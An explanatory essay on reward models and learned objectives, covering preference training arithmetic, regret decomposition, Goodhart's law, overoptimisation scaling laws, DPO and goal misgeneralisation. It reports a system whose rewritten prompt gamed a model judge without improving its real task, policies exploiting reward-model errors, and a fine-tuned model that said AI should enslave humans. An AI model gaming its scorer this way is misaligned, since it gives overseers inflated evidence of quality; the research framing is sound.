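# When an AI system's success is scored by its own learned objective

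## What a learned score measures and whose loss matters

A learned objective is a quantity that developers fit from data and then train or select an AI system to maximise. The usual example is the output of a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between answers and then gives any new answer a numerical score. These scores take little effort to produce and are available immediately, so developers also use them to judge progress, for example to compare versions of a system, keep the best of several answers, or stop training when the score levels off. An own-terms score is a success measure that comes from the learned objective or from the learned system itself.

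The system's principal, the person or body it works for, has a different stake. The principal's true loss is how badly the outcome serves them, in their own terms, and their true reward is how well it does. A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose and gets a tidy, confident, wrong answer suffers a true loss however the reward model scored that answer. How much we can learn about the true loss from the system's own score depends on what that score measured. Preference training is a good first case because its arithmetic is explicit.

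### From comparisons to a policy

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, was developed for tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. One network learned a reward function that predicted the contractors' choices, and a second network learned to act in ways that earned a high predicted reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the learned reward function scored the rest.

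*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same method for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings for 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with no human labels, to adjust the language model so that the reward model gave its answers to 31,000 prompts higher scores.

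The last stage changes the policy, which is the rule by which a model chooses outputs. For a language model, the policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. To keep the policy near the fine-tuned model, OpenAI added a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far that distribution has moved from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward model's score is still a proxy reward, an imperfect quantity that training optimises in place of the true reward.

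### What the numbers mean

A reward model's score gets its meaning from the equation that ties it to people's choices. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry proposed independently in 1952, according to the short history in *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026). With r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two answers to one prompt, it reads:

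P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If answer a scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. The prediction rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. To fit the model, developers adjust r to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts that answer 2 points behind.

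The equation also requires choices to be consistent. If people choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, the score gaps add up, so the equation implies that they choose a over c 88% of the time. Real choices need not fit this pattern. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley-Terry score exists only if the log-odds of the choices sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Otherwise, the fitted score is a compromise that can reverse the ranking people would give after thinking it over.

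Because the equation uses only differences between scores, the score has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer to another leaves each predicted choice unchanged. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best attainable learned value nonetheless shifts by the average of the added constants, though no answer has changed. A mean reward of 3.1 is therefore uninformative until someone fixes a zero. OpenAI fixed one for InstructGPT by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. For similar reasons, a poem scoring higher than a piece of code isn't evidence that the poem is the better answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

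The gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds of annotators choosing one over the other, so a gap of 2 means that they pick a about 7.4 times for every time they pick b. The gap measures how reliably annotators favour an answer, which can differ greatly from how much good the answer does. Suppose that 98% of annotators prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and that only 60% prefer a correct drug dose to a plausible wrong one, because most of them cannot tell which is correct. Avoiding the spelling mistake is then worth 3.9 points, and giving the correct dose is worth 0.4.

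*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows algebraically that choice probabilities depend on the reward weights divided by a temperature, which represents how noisy the choices are. Multiplying both by the same factor therefore changes nothing observable. If annotators become more consistent, the gaps between learned scores widen even if the answers are no better than before. Engineers choose the scale themselves. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports rescaling the learned reward every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value picked by trial because it kept training stable.

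Whether a predicted 88% matches an observed 88% has to be tested, and reward models have done fairly well on familiar data. Those in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) were well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly under-confident when harmlessness comparisons were added. But they were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly, and optimisation produces high-scoring answers. To guard against the opposite error, overconfidence, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated open-source reward models against half of its data before relying on their probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated score forecasts only what annotators will choose.

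### Annotators, users and principals

Annotators are rarely the principal. The InstructGPT labellers had not written the prompts they judged, and the paper acknowledges that they could misread what a user wanted. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what it really cared about. OpenAI therefore knew that the reward model was learning a somewhat different objective from the company's own, and it left the conflict for later work.

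A learned score also reflects annotators' habits of judgement. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that if annotators favour familiar formats or concise answers without attending to the content, a Bradley-Terry model can represent that preference perfectly. A close fit to the comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the annotators were looking at what matters.

A single score also stands in for many people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a model of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by a Bradley-Terry rule, with a constant β that sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices.

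Under their assumptions, a reward model can give a higher score to the answer with lower average utility. In an example with β = 5, three-quarters of users get 0.2 more utility from answer a than from answer b, and choose a 73% of the time. The other quarter get 1.0 more from b, and almost never choose a. Over the whole population, a wins 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.2 higher, although average utility is 0.10 higher under b. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the score, because a person who chooses b 99% of the time adds only slightly more to b's count than one who chooses it 90% of the time.

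Gölz and colleagues measure distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average utility that any policy could reach and the average utility that the trained policy delivers. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, even with unlimited users. At β = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so for some populations the trained policy delivers at most about two-fifths of the best possible average utility. Standard preference training has a distortion of at least roughly β, and under a limit on KL divergence its distortion can grow exponentially in β. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, and distortion may be much lower for a real one.

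### True regret in three parts

Suppose that someone has nevertheless converted the learned score into the principal's unit. Write J(p) for the true value of a policy p, meaning the average true reward of its outputs over the prompts it receives, and J′(p) for its learned value, the same average taken with the learned score. Let p⋆ be the truly best policy and p the one that training chose. The true regret, which is the reward lost by using p instead of p⋆, splits as follows:

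J(p⋆) − J(p) = [J(p⋆) − J′(p⋆)] + [J′(p⋆) − J′(p)] + [J′(p) − J(p)]

This always holds because the J′(p⋆) and J′(p) terms cancel. The brackets are, in order, how much the learned score underrates the best policy, the gap between the two policies' learned scores, and how much the learned score overrates the chosen policy. Jin, Yang and Wang prove a version of this in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) for systems that learn sequences of actions from a fixed dataset. They call the three parts intrinsic uncertainty, optimisation error and spurious correlation.

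Some numbers make it concrete.

| Policy | True value J | Learned value J′ |
|---|---|---|
| Truly best, p⋆ | 10 | 6 |
| Chosen, p | 4 | 9 |

The learned score is too low for the best policy by 10 − 6 = 4. The best policy's learned value minus the chosen policy's is 6 − 9 = −3, and the score is too high for the chosen policy by 9 − 4 = 5. These three terms sum to 6, the true regret. If no policy has a learned value above 9, regret by the learned objective is zero. Anyone watching only the learned score would then conclude that training could not have gone better, although the principal has lost 60% of the achievable value.

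In the equation, an own-terms score bears only on the learned gap. It can only bound that gap, because nobody knows which policy is p⋆. If p has the highest learned value of any policy, the gap cannot be positive. More training against the same score does not help with the other terms. If p's learned value rises by 1 and its true value stays the same, the learned gap falls by 1, the overrating rises by 1, and true regret does not change. Bounding the two outer brackets requires evidence or assumptions about how J′ relates to J.

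The missing zero does not affect the total here. If we add 10 to every learned value in the table, the brackets become −6, −3 and 15, which still sum to 6. But the outer brackets each shift by 10, so neither means much alone unless J and J′ share a scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the same warning about the gap between proxy and true reward, which changes with the proxy's units or offset. He adds that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all outputs correctly. This is the simplest case of two reward functions that assign different values but rank all policies the same way.

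Overrating is the hard part to control, and Jin and colleagues explain why with a choice among simple actions. The best policy does not depend on the data, so if the estimates are right on average, the error in valuing it is also zero on average. But the learner chooses a policy because its estimate is high, and a lucky error is one way to get a high estimate. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and a learner tries each once and sees its value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The action that looks best will show a value of about 1.5 on average, or about 2.5 with a hundred actions, even though the estimate for each action is unbiased.

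### Goodhart's law and three faults

This problem is generally called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Lambert also quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms it covers. For learned scores, it helps to separate three faults, because a check that exposes one can miss the others.

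A score can be in the wrong unit. The reward model may correctly predict annotators' choices on the very answers the system gives, but those choices are a poor guide to benefit. Examples are the spelling mistake that outweighs the drug dose and the answer that wins 55% of comparisons but leaves users worse off on average. This fault can occur without any optimisation. Correcting it takes a different kind of evidence, such as what happened to the people who acted on the answers, rather than more comparisons from the same annotators.

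A learned score can also be fitted to the wrong distribution of cases. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how this usually happens. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, and on similar responses it agrees well with the gold reward, a stronger reward model that stands in for true reward in experiments. As training raises the score, the policy produces responses that the data barely covers, and the agreement breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant, who call this the extremal variant, compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Researchers have often measured the result, called overoptimisation, in which true reward levels off or falls while the proxy keeps rising. Labelling the new responses can fix the problem, at least until the policy shifts again.

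The remaining fault is that training optimises the policy against the scorer itself, so the policy drifts towards whichever of the scorer's errors raise its score. Some of this is pure selection. If true quality and the scorer's noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is noise. The errors also don't have to involve outputs that the policy rarely produces. Wahi constructs an example with five possible outputs, in which the scorer overvalues a worthless output that the starting policy already produces half of the time. Mild optimisation raises the proxy from 0.75 to 0.87 and cuts true reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

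Wahi also reports a production case in which an automatic process rewrote a system's prompt to raise its scores from a model judge. One rewrite adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A system that has learned to get high scores from its judge can also get them on new examples, so testing it on new inputs with the same judge could well confirm the gain.

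## What training and held-out losses certify

Before anyone optimises against a reward model, developers usually judge it by its loss, the average penalty for its predictions. The training loss averages over the comparisons used to fit the model, so overfitting can lower it. The held-out loss averages over comparisons the developers kept back, so overfitting to the training comparisons doesn't lower it, but it still has sampling error. If the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.5 across comparisons, the average over 2,000 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about 0.01.

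Even an exact held-out loss is only a proxy for what developers want to know, which is how often the model will rank two answers wrongly. They don't train on that count directly because a small change to a score has no effect on it until a ranking reverses, so the count has no useful gradient. A smooth surrogate loss, such as the −log sigmoid penalty in preference training, provides one, but it leaves open what a low surrogate loss implies about errors.

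### When a low loss means few errors

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives the standard answer. Its theorem relates a model's excess error, which is its error rate minus the lowest rate any rule could achieve on the same data, to its excess loss, which is the same difference for the surrogate loss. For every model and data distribution, the excess loss is at least some fixed function of the excess error, and that function depends only on which loss the developer chose. With a suitable loss, the function is zero only when the excess error is zero, so driving the excess loss to zero also drives the excess error to zero.

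A loss is suitable if, wherever one label is likelier than the other, failing to favour the likelier label gives a strictly higher expected loss than the best available score. Bartlett and colleagues call this classification calibration. The logistic loss has this property, but some reasonable-looking losses lack it. In one of their examples, the loss falls smoothly as the score moves towards the correct label, except for a kink at zero. Whenever the likelier label has a probability below two-thirds, the score that minimises the expected loss is zero. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss without favouring either label in any of those cases.

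The theorem covers only the error that comes from using a surrogate. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) point out that the usual consistency results need the chosen class of models to contain a best possible classifier. If it doesn't, the model in the class with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the one with the lowest error rate, even with unlimited data.

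### The logistic bound, with numbers

For preference training we can derive the bound in a few lines. Let q be the true probability that people choose answer a over answer b, and p the model's prediction. The expected loss on that pair is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of people's choices, is the part of the loss that no model can remove. KL(q‖p), the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, is the excess loss. With natural logarithms, both parts are in nats. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) gives the same split for any number of labels.

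If the model ranks the pair against the majority, it disagrees with people's choices |2q − 1| more often than the best ranking would. In that case p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, so |2q − 1| is at most 2|q − p|. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(q‖p) is at least 2(q − p)². Putting these together, the excess ranking error on the pair is at most √(2 × KL(q‖p)). Because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, the same holds over all pairs:

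excess ranking error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees an excess ranking error of at most 0.20. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) derives the same square-root relationship with a different argument, for rules that assign treatments to patients.

A simple case nearly attains the bound of 0.20. Suppose people choose a over b 60% of the time on every pair, and the model always puts that probability just under 50%. Its excess loss is 0.0201 nats, but it ranks every pair the wrong way round. It therefore disagrees with 60% of choices, whereas the correct ranking would disagree with 40%.

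Because the bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most one percentage point requires an excess loss of no more than 0.00005 nats. Changing the loss helps little. Bao and Takatsu prove that for a broad class of losses that reward accurate probabilities, the guaranteed distance between predicted and true probabilities cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. The hinge loss, which many older classifiers use, has a bound on classification error that is linear in the excess loss, but it doesn't yield probabilities.

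Bartlett and colleagues show that the bound tightens when few cases are close to an even split. If at least 90% of people agree on every pair, each misranked pair adds at least 0.37 nats of excess loss, so a model with an average excess loss of 0.02 nats can misrank at most about 5% of pairs. Its excess ranking error is then at most 0.044.

### The unknown floor

Developers see the raw loss, but the bound depends on the excess, which is the raw loss minus the lowest achievable loss. Take a reward model with a held-out loss of 0.60 nats. If people agree 73% of the time on every pair, the lowest achievable loss is 0.58 nats, and the bound on excess ranking error is about 0.18. If they agree 88% of the time, the lowest achievable loss is 0.37 nats, and the bound for the same model is about 0.68.

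Comparing models puts a lower limit on a model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the entropy of people's choices, but no upper limit. If one model has a loss of 0.60 and a second reaches 0.55 on the same pairs, the first has an excess of at least 0.05, give or take sampling error. But even if many models get no lower than 0.60, a better one could still exist. Showing that the excess is small requires a lower limit on the entropy, for instance from asking many annotators about the same pairs. Even then, the excess only measures error in predicting annotators' choices, and annotators may prefer the wrong drug dose.

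### What selection does to the bound

The held-out loss measures how well the reward model does on answers from the same source as the held-out pairs. Developers then use the reward model to pick answers, which changes the distribution of answers. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the n, so selection can make any answer, or any group of answers, at most n times as likely. If the reward model greatly overrates 2% of the policy's answers, these make up at most 8% of the selected answers at n = 4. At n = 50 the limit is 100%, so the low starting error rate no longer limits how many of the selected answers are overrated.

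The exact worst case for best-of-n is slightly milder. If the overrated answers outscore all others, one of them is selected whenever at least one is sampled. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 228. Reinforcement learning can reach 100%, because it can move the policy entirely onto the overrated answers. This makes each of them 50 times as likely and produces a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats.

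The ranking guarantee also weakens. When a best-of-n answer is compared with an ordinary one, a given pair can be up to n times more likely than before, so the average excess loss can be up to n times larger. For the model with an excess loss of 0.02, the bound becomes 0.20 × √n, which reaches 1 at n = 25 and then guarantees nothing. If both answers come from best-of-n, this happens at n = 5.

These are worst cases. If the reward model's errors were unrelated to its scores, the overrated share would stay at 2%. The held-out loss doesn't show which situation holds, because it averages the errors regardless of whether they are at the top of the ranking.

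### Benchmark accuracy and the optimised policy

Reward-model benchmarks report accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy is usually the share of prompts on which the model scores a known better answer above a worse one. Whether it predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model has to be tested empirically, and the result depends heavily on how the benchmark's designers choose the answers to compare.

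Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this on mathematics, where a correct final answer can stand in for true reward. They scored 14 public reward models under 16 benchmark designs. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 solutions to problems from the MATH500 test set, and used some of them to train policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One benchmark design copied the mathematics part of the widely used RewardBench, which pairs a correct human solution with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. A stricter design used three correct and three wrong solutions from a varied pool of models, and gave credit only if every correct solution outscored every wrong one.

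Here are four of the reward models, with solutions written by the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | RewardBench-style accuracy | Stricter accuracy | Correct after best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1 | 8.1 | 26.2 |
| Skywork Reward Llama 8B | 97.8 | 20.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Math PRM 7B | 66.4 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| ReasonEval 7B | 14.8 | 13.9 | 37.0 |

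Across all 14, RewardBench-style accuracy explains about 3% of the variation in best-of-64 results (r² = 0.03) and the stricter accuracy about 94%, based on the published scores. Length accounts for part of the difference. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the step-by-step machine solutions 407, so a reward model could do well on the RewardBench design by preferring short answers. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions in its own style, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2%.

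A good reward-model benchmark can predict best-of-n results well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark and best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models. The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. In 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they shared the policy's model lineage and suited its training prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different lineage and often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results, and they advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

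A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of the scores it gives to answers. Best-of-n also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, training is slow no matter how accurately the model ranks them. The minimum time to gain a fixed amount of reward grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold.

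Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a gold reward model without changing its rankings. A policy trained on this perfectly accurate copy improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which they built to show that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, and they caution that it does not hold in general. With longer training, less accurate reward models stopped increasing true reward sooner.

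*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and models with similar accuracy led to different policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still describes the gap between accuracy and performance as a recurring challenge. A benchmark can also become too specialised. Kim and colleagues measured how far each reward model's score diverged from true reward under optimisation. Benchmark designs tuned to predict this divergence very closely were worse at predicting PPO results than some other designs (r² of 0.74, against more than 0.83).

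### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a known solution: the policy that maximises a reward r minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

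r(answer) = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

This is the policy's implicit reward. The constant does not affect the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can use the implicit reward there directly. A loss below 0.69 nats on a pair means the implicit reward favours the chosen answer.

The implicit reward can favour the chosen answer while the policy still favours the rejected one. Suppose that the reference policy is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one, and that β is 0.1. If training improves the chosen answer's relative odds by a factor of e⁵, the implicit reward favours that answer by 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, but the policy is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected answer. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues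 found that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets.

The loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely and a third becomes more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, also from 2024, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others. Its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

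### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, even though no preferences are involved. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can recognise. The autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on how many features are active, or how strongly. A low loss therefore certifies that a few features are enough to rebuild the activations, but not that those features match concepts, because the loss doesn't measure that.

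Lowering a sparse autoencoder's training loss can even make its features less accurate. If a feature for the word "short" is active, activating a separate feature for "begins with s" adds to the sparsity penalty. The autoencoder can avoid this added penalty by folding the spelling information into the "short" feature. The "begins with s" feature then looks sensible on most words but fails to activate on "short".

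Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results when used to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear classifier on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers built on a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues in the same year, compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that better scores on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was slightly worse on those proxies but much better at separating concepts.

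Peng, Movva and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already know how to label, and that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. The distinction seems fair, but researchers still have to check whether a discovery is real by some means other than the loss.

### Full reward for the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a system can earn all of a training reward that is exactly what the developer intended and still learn a different goal. In the classic case, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, and held-out levels with the coin in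 its usual place would not have distinguished the two goals either.

A few unusual levels may not be enough to fix this. If the coin is elsewhere in one training level per thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, which is easy to mistake for ordinary imperfection. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) proves that, for this reason, training that nearly maximises average reward can leave the agent with a wrong goal, while training that nearly minimises worst-case regret over levels cannot. In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods that searched for high-regret levels were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that met the worst-case standard.

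Language models can also generalise in ways that their training loss does not reveal. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a security class, although the assistant's replies still contained insecure code.

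## Reward-model scores under optimisation

The highest of several unbiased scores is too high on average, as in the earlier example of the ten worthless actions. The real share of the gain depends on the size of the errors, how strongly the developers select, and whether the errors are concentrated among high-scoring answers.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. If an analyst picks the highest of three estimates with independent, standard normal errors, and the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when one option is clearly best, because the errors then have less influence on the choice. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for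 the first case.

Suppose a reward model's score for each answer is the sum of the answer's true quality and an error, which are independent standard normal variables. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 answers averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Because quality and error have equal variance, on average half of that score is error. The chosen answer's true quality therefore averages 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the answer were chosen by true quality.

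More generally, the real share of a high score's excess over the average is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, the share of the score gain that reflects true quality drops from a half to a fifth. The best of 100 then has an average score of 5.61, which is higher than with the less noisy reward model, but its average true quality is lower, at 1.12.

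The statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the normal case, this shrinks each score towards the average by the share above. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking them corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking, and so the developers' choice, unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, the choice can change. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8.

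The same bias affects Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Each update moves an estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state, discounted for delay. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and updates pass the excess back to earlier states. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different experience. It uses one set to pick the action and the other to estimate its value, so an overestimate in the first set no longer inflates the result. For the ten worthless actions, the average estimate falls from 1.5 to 0. When the actions differ in value, the double estimate tends to be too low, because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action.

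Developers can take the same precaution with reward models by rescoring the chosen answer with a second model trained on separate comparisons. This removes the part of the gain that came from errors specific to the first model, but not the part that came from errors both models share.

### Rise and fall against a gold reward model

In the normal example, the chosen answer's average true quality always rises with more selection, from 1.09 at n = 10 to 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. A decline in true reward therefore needs another explanation, such as errors concentrated among the top-scoring answers or errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

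Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of such a decline in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

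Their formulas give the gain in gold reward, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and β governs the decline in both formulas. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

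Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so knowing a safe KL budget for one method is of little help in setting one for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could be sensitive to training settings.

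*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also uses the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If α and β stay fixed and distances add up across rounds, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. At the distance where the gold reward would peak in a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. The formula must break down for very short rounds, because otherwise adding rounds could increase the gain without limit.

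### How much the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for the largest gain that the data can support. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. If developers have M comparisons and keep the policy within K nats of its starting point, then

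average gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. The first uses the KL budget. The starting policy's choice of answer is independent of the rewards, so the reward of its answer is normal with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound to σ√(2K).

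The second bound depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one yields only the average reward. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of zero and about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

For example, when p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.26σ, and increasing the KL budget beyond 5.3 nats does not raise this bound. Best-of-n reaches 5.3 nats at about n = 550. With a million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit is 4.45σ, only 37% higher. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain approaches at least 71% of the bound as the data and the KL budget grow.

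The bound describes what a good use of the data could achieve. A policy that exploits its proxy's errors can do much worse, and even fall below its starting point. The model also makes the strong simplifying assumption that rewards are independent, which means that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers, so whether the formula describes them is an empirical question.

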